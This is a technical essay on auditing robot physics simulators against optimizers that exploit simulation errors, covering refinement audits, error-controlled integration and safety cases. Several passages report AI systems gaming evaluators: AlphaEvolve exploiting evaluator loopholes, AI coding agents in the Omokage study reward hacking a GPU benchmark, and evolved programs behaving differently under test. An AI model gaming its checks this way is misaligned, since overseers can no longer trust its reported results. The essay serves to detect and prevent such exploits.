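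Some agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. The table shows the average scores for three of the nine agents. An attempt scores 0 if the agent misses the goal and up to 1 if it reaches the goal, with 1 for taking the shortest path.

| Agent | Habitat, sliding on | Habitat, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
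| Color camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from color, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

With sliding on, the three agents looked equally good. On the robot, the one trained without sliding was clearly better.

Across all nine agents, the correlation between success rates in Habitat and on the robot was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to 0.844 when Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off. For the path scores, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of agents that Habitat ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. Because there were only nine agents, the rough 95 percent intervals are wide, from −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also chose the final setting from 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise because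 it gave the highest correlation in these trials, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new agents.

A refinement audit would have missed most of this problem. Habitat measured the length of each 25-centimeter move as the straight-line distance from its start to its end, even if that line cut through a wall. Splitting each move into ten shorter ones would have made the path lengths more accurate, but the agent would still have slid past the obstacle and reached its goal.

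MuJoCo had a similar problem in the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* quotes their explanation of box surfing: an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. Making the time step smaller does not change this rule. The hiders also removed ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. That trick may have depended on the step size, but the account does not mention a test at smaller steps.

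If the simulator is a neural network, it can contain unrealistic rules that nobody wrote. *AI Finds A Way* also describes an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, but this strategy did not work in the real game. The network predicted the game one frame at a time, so an auditor would have had no smaller step to try.

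The remedy is to compare the simulator with the real system and correct the rules that differ. *AI Finds A Way* and the Habitat study show that such exploits occur, although neither reports a refinement audit of them. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same kind of correlation to study robot arms and hands. The correlation between results in a standard simulated benchmark and results on real robots was −0.475, so programs that did better in the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. For simulations built to match the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

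A high correlation shows that a simulator ranks typical programs well. It is much weaker evidence about one program that an optimizer picked from thousands of candidates, because that program may depend on a rule that none of the compared programs used. Developers can also correct only the rules they know are wrong. Some errors are built into the contact model, such as the gap under sliding objects, which remains as the time step shrinks.

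### Faults that every run shares

The runs at $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$ use the same program, so they are not independent tests. Suppose that 60 of 100 exploits depend on the step size and the other 40 depend on an unrelated fault in the collision code. Three refinements might catch all 60, but even ten more would still miss the other 40.

Zhou and colleagues documented such a fault in PhysX, which kept throwing a can out of a basket even when they gave the solver more iterations. An optimizer searching for ways to throw objects could have found throws that still worked with the extra iterations.

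The fault can also be in the software around the physics. *AI Finds A Way* describes early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II in which learning agents were supposed to control small armies in battle. Their rewards rose as expected, but the agents had only learned to leave the area in which they had control, which handed their armies to the game's competent built-in AI. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the battles, and they fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

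The control period is a harder case, because the auditor keeps it fixed on purpose. Many simulators let a motor's torque jump to a new value at each decision. Suppose a policy switches a joint between full forward and full reverse every 20 milliseconds. A real motor may need several milliseconds to reverse its torque, so it would shake the joint less. Every run in the audit contains the same instant jumps, so the results can agree perfectly. An auditor can test for this separately by adding a realistic motor delay. But sound policies can also fail this test, because they learned with the original timing, so a failure is weak evidence of an exploit.

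An independently written second physics engine can expose faults in the first engine's code, but not a fault that both engines share. According to Kadian and colleagues, the simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab, like Habitat, let agents slide along walls by default, and this behavior was common in simulators built on game engines. An agent that exploited sliding in Habitat might therefore have passed a test in any of these other simulators.

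Two engines may also load the same faulty model of the robot or the room. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5 percent of the triangles from their scans, the correlation between simulation and reality fell by 23 percent. A second engine using the same damaged scans would have had the same holes.

Failure in a second engine is also hard to interpret. In the shaking test by Jia and colleagues, the same grasp held in all 90 trials in one engine and in none in another. Success in a second engine is therefore useful evidence that a behavior is sound, but failure is mainly a reason for the auditor to look for the cause.

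### Events between the checks

Even separately written code can miss an event that happens between two checks. This argument is well known in numerical integration, where William Kahan and, separately, Lyness and Kaganove wrote about the limits of programs that calculate the area under a curve.

Such a program evaluates the curve at a finite number of points and estimates the area from those values. To fool it, first run it on a curve that is zero everywhere, and record the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at which it evaluates the curve. Then construct the function

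$$g(x) = c\,(x-x_1)^2(x-x_2)^2\cdots(x-x_n)^2,$$

where $c$ is a positive number. This function is zero at every recorded point and positive everywhere else. When the program runs on $g$, it gets the same values as before, so it picks the same points and again reports an area of zero. The true area is positive, and a larger $c$ makes it as large as one likes. The argument also covers programs that use earlier values to decide where to look next, as error-controlled integrators do. It fails only if the program picks some points at random or knows something about the curve in advance.

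A refinement audit is easier to fool than this, because its check times overlap. The checks in the runs at $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$ all fall on multiples of $h/8$, so those runs look at no moments that the finest run does not also cover. Suppose the rules penalize a joint for leaving its allowed range, and the true penalty varies as

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{8\pi t}{h}\right).$$

This is zero at every check in all four runs. The audit would report no penalty and perfect convergence, although the true average is half the maximum.

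With a time step of 2 milliseconds, this penalty would rise and fall 4,000 times per second, which is too fast for any ordinary robot arm. Limits of this kind on how fast things can change are what restores a guarantee. Let $d$ be the distance between a point on the robot and a flat wall. If the point never moves faster than $V$, then between two checks

$$d \ge d_{\min} - \frac{Vh}{2},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smaller of the distances at the two checks. If its acceleration never exceeds $A$, a much tighter bound applies:

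$$d \ge d_{\min} - \frac{Ah^2}{8}.$$

At a top speed of 10 meters per second and a step of 2 milliseconds, the point has to be at least 10 millimeters from the wall at every check to rule out a collision in between. At $h/8$, 1.25 millimeters is enough. If the acceleration stays below 100 m/s², the required distance is only 0.05 millimeters even at the original step. A similar bound applies to scores that integrate a quantity over time: if the quantity's second derivative never exceeds $M$, the trapezoidal rule's error over $T$ seconds is at most $TMh^2/12$.

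These limits have to come from the masses, motors and laws of motion, not from the samples, because the function that fools the program also looks smooth at the sampled points. A limit on acceleration fails when rigid bodies collide, because their velocities change instantly. A speed limit may still hold, but not for a behavior that gains false energy and moves faster than its motors should allow. The bounds cover only the time between checks, so they do not correct errors in the positions at the checks.

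It is well known that objects in physics simulators can pass through thin walls between collision checks. No published study seems to show an optimized behavior that passed an audit at a smaller time step in this way. The best evidence that optimizers find gaps between checks comes from mathematics.

### How AlphaEvolve exploited discrete checks

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only a finite number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

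In Georgiev and colleagues' first problem, the evaluator scored functions by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. The researchers did not repeat the experiment, but write that they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can integrate these exactly. It must also find the lowest point of a curve calculated from the function. For step functions, this curve consists of straight segments, so the evaluator only needs to check their endpoints.

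Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can have at each density of connections, where a triangle is three nodes that all connect to each other. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one on a graph of triangle density against connection density, joined neighboring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them. But the curve of the true minimum bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two correct points can run below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

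Georgiev and colleagues fixed this with a smoothness bound. The minimum triangle density never falls as the connection density $\rho$ rises, and it rises with a slope of at most 3. If one network has connection density $\rho_1$ and triangle density $t_1$, the true curve is therefore no higher than $t_1$ to the left of $\rho_1$, and no higher than

$$t_1 + 3(\rho - \rho_1)$$

to the right. The new evaluator measured the area under these limits. This area can never be smaller than the true one, so cutting off the bulges no longer helped, and the search converged to the correct curve.

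The problem closest to a physics simulation was a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around two corners in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of small shifts and rotations. The evaluator started with an object that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor as the object moved. Part of the object could have passed through a wall between two positions if the moves were large, so Georgiev and colleagues smoothed the path into very small moves and rigorously verified which parts stayed inside throughout. They estimated the object's volume at 1.84 and proved that it was at least 1.81, so it still improved on the best earlier candidate, which had a volume of about 1.77.

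For a problem about polynomials, they measured each polynomial at a limited number of points during the search and then checked the finished results at more points, which is very close to a refinement audit. In other problems, they replaced rounded arithmetic with exact fractions. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) took this further in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used ordinary rounded arithmetic to search for a better bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. They then converted the solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. This certified a bound of 2.371177, compared with the previous record of 2.371339. Without this step, a difference that small could easily have been a rounding error.

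Exact certificates do not depend on samples, so they work even when the search has been optimizing against the evaluator. They are much harder to get for a robot. Georgiev and colleagues found that standard geometry libraries often failed after thousands of intersections because errors accumulated, and a contact simulation can involve millions of such calculations. If the motion is chaotic, the guaranteed range for each position would also widen exponentially until it was useless.

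### Thousands of exploits

Suppose an optimizer produces 10,000 exploits that all score higher than the best sound behavior, and an audit rejects 99.9 percent of them. On average, ten will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.995 percent. If any pass, the highest-scoring behavior that passed is an exploit. The table shows the chance of this outcome for different numbers of exploits and different audits.

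| Exploits that outscore every sound behavior | Audit rejects 99% | Audit rejects 99.9% | Audit rejects 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

To reduce the risk to 5 percent with 10,000 exploits, the audit would have to reject about 99.9995 percent of them.

If an audit rejects 99.9 percent of exploits, an auditor who tests only the winner, and discards the whole search if it fails, has a 0.1 percent risk of accepting an exploit. But a team that has spent weeks on a search will probably test the runner-up next. If it goes down the list until something passes, it faces the risk shown in the table.

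The calculation assumes that each exploit has an independent chance of passing. In an evolutionary search, many candidates are close relatives that use the same trick. Suppose the 10,000 exploits belong to ten families of 1,000, and the audit passes or rejects each family as a whole. Ten exploits still pass on average, but the chance that any exploit passes is only 1 percent. Real searches probably fall between these two cases.

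The chance that the winner is an exploit also depends on how much higher exploits score. If ten exploits and 1,000 sound behaviors pass, and the exploits score no better on average, the winner has only about a 1 percent chance of being an exploit. Reducing the scoring advantage of exploits can therefore help as much as improving the audit. Georgiev and colleagues recognized some exploits by their mathematically impossible scores. An auditor can similarly reject a robot that gains more energy than its motors supplied. This check doesn't stop exploits that stay within the physical limit, but it limits how much they can gain.

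A second audit helps if it misses different exploits from the first. Suppose ten of 10,000 exploits pass the first audit. If the second independently rejects 99 percent of the exploits it tests, the chance that any pass both is about 10 percent. If it misses the same exploits as the first, all ten still pass. This problem follows from arithmetic, but nobody seems to have measured how often such audits reject exploits in a physics simulator.

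### Behaviors that change under test

The best-known example comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

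Replication rates stayed constant at first, but then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating, so the test measured no improvement and let them live. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

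Selection kept the organisms that happened to pass the test, so they did not need to understand it. A simulated robot could in principle pass an audit the same way. In some engines, a resting object sinks less deeply into the surface beneath it at a smaller time step, so a policy that receives exact positions could tell the step sizes apart. It could then use an exploit at the original step and walk normally at smaller ones. Selection would favor this only if audit results influenced which policies survived. If the auditor tests a policy once, after the search, the policy could have this ability only by accident. There seems to be no published case of this in a physics simulator.

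In the closest evidence from robot simulation, the program disturbing the agents seems to have found the exploit, rather than the agents themselves. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment by Dennis and colleagues in which a program applied forces to two learning agents. It was meant to create useful challenges for both, but its reward rose with the difference between their scores. It seemed to learn to tell the agents apart and disturbed one much more than the other. The researchers never fully determined how it did this.

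A program can also rely on a special property of the test inputs without detecting that it is being tested. *Omokage* (2026) studied AI agents that write fast programs for graphics processors. One task was to factor a matrix by LU decomposition, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations. All the test matrices were strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that in each row the diagonal entry was larger than all the others combined. Five AI models replaced LU decomposition with Jacobi iteration, which repeatedly improves a guess and works well on such matrices. Their programs exceeded the benchmark's performance bound by up to 54 times. On other matrices, Jacobi iteration is slower or fails.

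A tighter tolerance would not have exposed this shortcut, because Jacobi iteration converges to the right answer on every diagonally dominant matrix. The task description mentioned diagonal dominance, so the agents had some reason to use it. The researchers still counted the shortcut as reward hacking and switched to general matrices. Four models had also exploited a shortest-path task in which so many connections had zero length that every distance was zero. The researchers counted this as reward hacking and changed that task too. When they ran all the agents again, only one program still exceeded the bound, by calculating with reduced precision.

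Tests with better inputs still missed some errors. *Omokage* reports a further search for errors in 67 programs that had passed. An automated investigator flagged 77 possible bugs, and a second check reproduced 56 of them. The researchers failed 28 programs, half for wrong outputs and half for engineering errors such as crashes.

### Comparing the remedies

An auditor can go beyond ordinary refinement in four main ways: randomized steps, a held-out audit, a second engine and hardware trials. A held-out audit uses starting positions, disturbances or step sizes that were not used in the search or in choosing the winner. The table shows how well each remedy should work against each problem. Most entries are based on argument, because no study seems to have compared the four remedies on the same exploits.

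| Problem | Seen in physics simulators? | Randomized steps | Held-out audit | Second engine | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic rule | yes | no help | little help | if its rules differ | strong |
| Fault shared by all runs | yes | no help | little help | if its code differs | strong |
| Event between checks | at coarse steps | good | if it checks at new times | if it checks differently | strong |
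| Thousands of exploits | argued only | some help | if its blind spots differ | if its blind spots differ | strong, but few tests |
| Different behavior under test | argued only | some help | good the first time | some help | strong if conditions are realistic |

Randomized steps work best against a behavior that has adapted to fixed check times. Suppose a violation lasts a tenth of a step. One run with a random starting time has a 10 percent chance of catching it, and eight such runs have a 57 percent chance. Eight evenly spaced checks per step would have an 80 percent chance if the violation's timing were unrelated to the checks. But if selection has placed the violation between those checks, they never catch it, while the random runs still have a 57 percent chance. Both methods can miss very short violations.

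A held-out audit loses value each time a behavior fails and the team uses the result to pick another, because the audit has then become part of the selection. The team then needs new test conditions, or at least a record of how many behaviors it tried.

Hardware trials are the strongest test, but they are slow. Kadian and colleagues ran 405 trials on their robot at about six minutes each, which took 40.5 hours, or five working days with a person watching. The same tests took less than a minute in simulation. At that hardware rate, testing 10,000 behaviors once each would take 1,000 hours, so most teams can test only a few final candidates this way. The measurements also have to be accurate enough to tell whether a trial succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal, but position estimates from its wheel and motion sensors were off by about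 40 centimeters on average. The team added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimeters.

Exploits can also arise in real hardware. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved physical circuits to generate a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed because the scoring system sampled its output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles, and the signals were steady enough over that time.

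## Should the audit come after optimization, during it, or be built into the simulator?

A team can audit only the winning behavior, audit candidates during the search, or use a simulator that estimates its own error at every step. Auditing only the winner takes little compute, but if the winner is an exploit, the search may have been wasted. Auditing candidates during the search catches exploits earlier, but selection can then favor behaviors that happen to pass the checks.

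### The cost of checking early

Running a behavior at $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$ takes 2, 4 and 8 times as much computing as the original run, or 14 times in total. That is very little compared with a whole search. Each of the soft-robot searches of Cheney and colleagues, with 30 robots in each of 1,000 generations, simulated about 30,000 robots. For a search of that size, the extra computing would be:

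| What the team runs | Extra computing, in original runs | Share of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Final winner at $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$ | 14 | 0.05% |
| Best of each generation at $h/2$ | 2,000 | 7% |
| Best of each generation at all three steps | 14,000 | 47% |
| Every candidate at $h/2$ | 60,000 | 200% |
| The whole search at $h/8$ instead of $h$ | 210,000 | 700% |

A late audit can still lead to a lot of extra computing if the winner fails. Suppose a step of $h/2$ would have prevented the exploit. The team has used 30,000 runs, and repeating the search at $h/2$ takes as much computing as 60,000 more, for a total of 90,000. If the team had checked the best of each generation, found the exploit in generation 200 and restarted then, the total would have been about 70,000, including the checks. On these assumptions, checking during the search reduces the expected computing if more than about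 9 percent of searches produce such an exploit.

### Re-simulation in Dymos

Some engineers already re-simulate their solutions routinely. Dymos is an open-source tool for trajectory optimization, which looks for the controls that best move a system to a goal. Many of its methods choose the states and controls on a whole grid of times at once instead of stepping forward in time, and "defect" constraints make them satisfy the equations of motion at selected points. If the grid is too coarse, the solution can meet every constraint and still not be a motion that the equations allow.

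Setting `simulate=True` makes Dymos integrate the equations forward under the optimized controls with a separate variable-step solver. OpenMDAO's *The Hull Problem*, part of the Dymos documentation, describes this as a check that the grid is dense enough. If the two solutions disagree, the user can choose a denser grid or let Dymos refine it automatically.

OpenMDAO's *The Van der Pol Oscillator* shows both steps. The task is to bring an oscillator to rest in ten seconds while keeping its motion and the control effort small. With 15 time segments, the re-simulated motion departs slightly from the optimized one near the end. In a second run with automatic refinement, Dymos estimated segment errors between about 0.000004 and 0.0095, all above the limit of 0.000001. It raised the polynomial order in every segment from three to five and optimized again. The minimized objective fell from 2.879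 to 2.873, so in this case the coarse grid had not made the solution look better than it was.

This is an easy case because the oscillator moves smoothly and never touches anything. The re-simulation is also an open-loop replay with the same equations, so it tests the time grid and not the model. But it takes only one more integration after an optimization that evaluated the model dozens of times, and robot researchers could add a similar setting to their own search programs.

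### What an optimizer can learn from the check

A team that audits during the search can use the results to refine the discretization or to change how candidates are scored. Automatic refinement in Dymos changes the grid without changing the objective, much as the solver check of Ott and colleagues shortened the step during training. A team could instead include the audit in the score, for example by rejecting candidates that fail or by scoring each one on its results at two step sizes.

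Some ways of combining results from two time steps create new exploits. Suppose a gait covers 10 meters at $h$ and 12 meters at $h/2$. First-order extrapolation gives 14 meters, so this gait would beat one that covers 13 meters at both steps. Extrapolation would therefore reward gaits for doing badly at $h$. Using the lower of the two scores avoids this, because the first gait would get only 10.

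But even the lower score favors exploits that work at both step sizes. In the earlier example of a point that passes through a 2-centimeter wall, a third of the passes also work at $h/2$. If the search required success at both step sizes, only those passes could win, and a final audit at $h/2$ would catch none of them. A run at $h/4$ would catch them all, so the final audit needs smaller steps than any used in the search.

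A check can also be a poor guide to what the team wants. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* fine-tuned a neural-network simulator in small stages to find when policies trained in it would stop walking. Only the walking scores guided this search, not the checks under study. On recordings of a walking robot, all 18 fine-tuned copies predicted the motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original simulator did. Yet policies trained in one copy, made with just 20 fine-tuning steps, could not walk. A team choosing a simulator by short-term prediction error would have preferred the damaged copies to the original.

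If a check fails during the search, the team should repair the simulator or shorten the time step, then score the candidates again. If the team instead subtracts a penalty from the score, the optimizer may find behaviors that avoid the penalty but still use the exploit.

### How error-controlled integration works

An error-controlled integrator computes each step in two ways and takes the difference between the results as an estimate $e$ of the error. If $e$ is within a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, the integrator accepts the step. Otherwise, it discards the step and tries a shorter one. For small steps, the estimate is roughly a constant times $h^p$, so the step that would just meet the limit is

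$$h_{\text{new}} = h\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 2, an error four times too large halves the step, and an error of a quarter of the limit doubles it.

Step doubling is a simple way to get the two results. The integrator takes one full step, then covers the same interval again in two half steps. For the weight on the spring, the two explicit Euler results differ by $h^2/4$ times the amplitude, or 0.25 percent at a step of 0.1 seconds. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the rule shortens the step to 0.063 seconds.

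The limit applies to each step, not to the whole run. Even when every step meets the limit and the integrator keeps the half-step result, the weight gains 37 percent in energy over ten seconds because the errors accumulate in the same direction. A limit 100 times tighter makes the steps ten times shorter and reduces the gain to about 3 percent. An auditor therefore still needs to run an error-controlled simulation several times, varying the error limit instead of the step size.

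### How CENIC handles contact

Makers of cars, aircraft and machinery have long used error-controlled integration. Robot simulators rarely do, because stiff contacts force ordinary error-controlled integrators to take tiny steps. *CENIC*, which Vince Kurtz and Alejandro Castro published in November 2025, describes an integrator designed to avoid this.

CENIC computes each step with the lagged scheme of Castro and colleagues, in which each minimization has a single solution, so the solver converges at any step size. CENIC therefore shortens a step only when the error is too large, whereas other implicit integrators often discard a step because their solver failed. It estimates the error by step doubling, which compares one full step with two half steps and so takes three minimizations. The full step and the first half step start from the same positions, so CENIC calculates distances between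 objects only twice. It keeps the result of the half steps. As a precaution, it makes the next step 10 percent shorter than its step-size formula allows and never more than five times as long as the last one.

Unusually, CENIC measures error only in positions. Kurtz and Castro explain this choice with the example of a ball dropped on a table. Simulations with steps of 1 and 5 milliseconds give similar positions throughout, but their velocities differ sharply around the impact because the ball reverses direction at slightly different times. If the error measure included velocity, every impact would force the integrator to take very small steps. Leaving velocity out made CENIC more than ten times faster in scenes with many contacts.

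Kurtz and Castro also tried a second-order method. It conserved the energy of a bouncing ball better, but it took 5 to 20 times as long to simulate a pile of hard spheres and cubes because it became unstable at larger steps. They chose step doubling partly because robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation. That choice is reasonable for testing an ordinary controller, but less so for a search that rewards any behavior that gains energy from simulation errors.

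### The dish rack and the suction gripper

For the main test, a person remotely controlled a real robot that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. Kurtz and Castro replayed the recorded arm movements in simulation. The table shows the speed of each simulation relative to real time, so 200 percent means two seconds of simulated motion per second of computing.

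| Setting | Speed | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| CENIC, error limit $10^{-1}$ | 218% | yes |
| CENIC, error limit $10^{-2}$ | 463% | yes |
| CENIC, error limit $10^{-3}$ | 342% | no |
| CENIC, error limit $10^{-4}$ | 132% | no |
| Fixed step of 20 ms | 102% | yes |
| Fixed step of 10 ms | 180% | yes |
| Fixed step of 2 ms | 43% | yes |
| Fixed step of 1 ms | 21% | no |

Among simulations without visible artifacts, such as objects rattling or passing through each other, the fastest with error control ran 16 times faster than the fastest with a fixed step. CENIC, which uses error control, took short steps while the objects tumbled onto the rack and longer ones as they settled, whereas the fixed-step simulation used 1-millisecond steps throughout.

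Error control is sometimes slower than a fixed step. When 20 hard objects fell into a box, CENIC took about 0.6 seconds to simulate ten seconds at an error limit of $10^{-3}$, compared with 0.26 seconds at a fixed step of 10 milliseconds. Tightening the limit adds fairly little computing time, though. Runs at $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ took 1.1 and 2.7 seconds, together about six times as long as the run at $10^{-3}$. An audit with three smaller fixed steps takes 14 times as long as the run it checks.

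In another test, a gripper made of many small suction cups picked up a box. Each cup was a light cylinder on a spring, and its pull rose from zero at a distance of 4 centimeters to 50 newtons at contact. With a fixed step of 10 milliseconds, the box went deep into the gripper. Such forces are difficult because they can move a light object far in one step. As a rough estimate, if a cup weighed 10 grams, a constant pull of 50 newtons would accelerate it to 50 meters per second in 10 milliseconds, and at that speed it would move half a meter per step.

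At an error limit of $10^{-3}$, CENIC simulated the pickup without this artifact. Unlike the fixed-step simulation, it also calculated how the suction would change during the step. Kurtz and Castro credit both error control and this calculation, so the test does not show how much error control contributed on its own.

### What the error estimate misses

Kurtz and Castro acknowledge that CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart, although a tighter limit usually helps. Part of the problem comes from step doubling. If an object flies past a thin wall without overlapping it at the start of any half step, the full-step and half-step calculations both miss the wall and agree. The estimated error stays small, so the integrator does not shorten the step.

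In free fall, CENIC's two results differ by $gh^2/4$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With positions in meters and an error limit of $10^{-3}$, this allows steps of about 20 milliseconds. An object thrown at 10 meters per second then moves 10 centimeters between collision checks and would pass through a 2-centimeter wall undetected 80 percent of the time. The user can prevent this by setting CENIC's maximum step size.

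Drumwright describes a method that guarantees separation for rigid convex bodies with flat faces. It divides the distance between two bodies by the highest speed at which they could approach each other, and takes no step longer than the result. When the bodies already touch, that distance is zero, so the method instead calculates how soon another corner could reach the plane that separates them. It prevents missed collisions but does not measure the accuracy of the motion, so it would complement error control.

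Contact forces can be wrong while the positions still look right. Kurtz and Castro simulated a small peg wedged between two fingers, once with CENIC and once with an error-controlled third-order Runge-Kutta integrator, both at an error limit of $10^{-3}$. CENIC gave steady forces, while the Runge-Kutta forces were noisy even though the motion looked accurate until the gripper dropped the peg. CENIC's error measure contains no forces either, and in a test with a box on a moving belt, it needed a limit of $10^{-8}$ to capture the sudden change in force when the box stopped sliding. A behavior that depends on such sudden changes needs a much tighter limit than $10^{-3}$.

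Drake now includes CENIC, and Drake's *CenicIntegrator Class Template Reference* lists further gaps. The error estimate leaves out the internal state of controllers and other connected systems, which CENIC advances with explicit Euler. If a gait controller contained an oscillator, its swings could grow like those of the weight on the spring without affecting the estimate. An optional setting reduces computation by holding motor commands and outside forces constant over a whole step. The full step and both half steps then use the same values, so their difference does not show the error from holding those values constant.

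An auditor also has to check two settings. By default, Drake reports contact forces that don't match the simulated motion, so anyone who logs forces or energy should turn on its sampled outputs. Users can also set a minimum time step and choose whether the simulation stops when meeting the error limit would require a shorter one. It should stop, and the search should count that run as a failure, because otherwise an optimizer could favor behaviors so violent that the integrator cannot meet the limit.

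The evidence for CENIC is promising but incomplete. Kurtz and Castro judged the dish-rack artifacts by eye, and the simulated objects did not follow the real objects' paths exactly, which they attribute to chaos and open-loop replay. They did not test CENIC against an optimizer, and they leave learning policies with it to future work. The convergence guarantee also requires contact forces that change smoothly as objects move. Their simplest contact model meets this condition for spheres and other smooth shapes, but not for the cubes in the hard pile.

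### Releases and GPU versions

Drake's March 2026 release included bug fixes for CENIC, and by version 1.56, Drake had added support for ball joints and for bodies kept a fixed distance apart. No independent test of CENIC or version for graphics processors (GPUs) seems to have appeared. Kurtz and Castro got all their results on a single processor thread.

Variable time steps are poorly suited to GPU simulators, which many teams use to train policies on thousands of simulated robots at once. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), GPU simulators favor methods that do the same work in every simulation, with little branching. Suppose 4,096 simulated robots wait for the slowest one before each decision, and each has a 1 percent chance of a collision that needs ten times as many steps. On average, 41 robots have such a collision, so the batch almost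 always runs at the slowest speed.

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) added adaptive time steps to a GPU version of MuJoCo to compute accurate gradients, which an optimizer uses to adjust a design and improve its score. Large steps distort these gradients, while small ones take more time and GPU memory. With adaptive steps, the simulator accurately recovered the dimensions of a real cube from its measured motion.

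But most new GPU simulators are designed mainly for speed. *Lodos* (2026), a paper on simulating detailed objects in close contact, still describes time-adaptive integration of stiff contacts as slow. Toyota Research Institute, which develops Drake, is working on solvers and contact models for the GPU engine Newton, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*. That work could eventually bring error control to GPUs.

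Until then, re-running a batch with a smaller fixed step suits GPUs better, because every robot still takes the same number of steps. *Sharing Structure, Not Decisions* (2026) did this to measure the accuracy of its own GPU simulator. In 128 held-out environments with a simulated press, it compared the simulator's results with a run at a quarter of the step size, and compared the Newton engine with a more accurate Newton run. Newton was faster when errors above about 14 millimeters were acceptable. Since each engine served as its own reference, the errors measure how well the engines converged, but not whether they converged to the right motion.

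### A combination for a small laboratory

A small laboratory can combine a few quick checks during the search with a thorough audit at the end. Before the search, the team should choose the time step $h$ by running several typical behaviors at finer steps. During the search, the program can compare each robot's energy with the work done by its motors, which adds little computation. Every ten generations, it can rerun the best candidate at $h/4$. If the score drops sharply, the team should stop, repair the simulator or shorten the step, and restart.

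After the search, the team tightens the contact solver and runs the winner at $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$. It then runs the winner from 200 slightly different starting states at both $h$ and $h/8$, to separate exploits from behaviors that are merely fragile. In a search of 30,000 runs, the checks at $h/4$ take as much computation as 400 original runs, and the final runs take as much as about 1,800. Together they add about 7 percent to the search's computation. If the robot model also works in Drake, a few runs with CENIC are a useful comparison. Drake can also run the same contact scheme with fixed steps, which helps separate the effect of the step from that of the contact model.

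### A combination for a safety case

A safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, needs stricter separation between the search and the audit. One group can run the search with whatever checks it likes. A second group should then choose the final step sizes, error limits and starting positions without telling the first, and record every behavior it receives, including those that fail. After a failure, the second group needs new test conditions.

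The second group also has to set limits for each hazard. If the thinnest relevant part is 5 millimeters thick and objects approach it at up to 1 meter per second, the simulator must check for collisions at least every 5 milliseconds. CENIC checks at each half step, so its maximum step should be 10 milliseconds. Error control does not correct model error, so a second engine and hardware trials are also necessary.

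Any force that could injure someone needs its own convergence test, because CENIC does not control errors in forces. Suppose the simulated peak force on a person's hand is 100 newtons at an error limit of $10^{-4}$ and 110 newtons at $10^{-5}$. With step doubling, a limit ten times tighter shortens the steps by a factor of about 3.2. If the force converges at first order, the remaining error is about $10/(3.2-1)$, or 4.6 newtons. Roache's safety factor for two runs is 3, which gives a margin of about 14 newtons. The safety case should assume a peak force of at least 124 newtons, before adding an allowance for differences between the simulator and the real robot.
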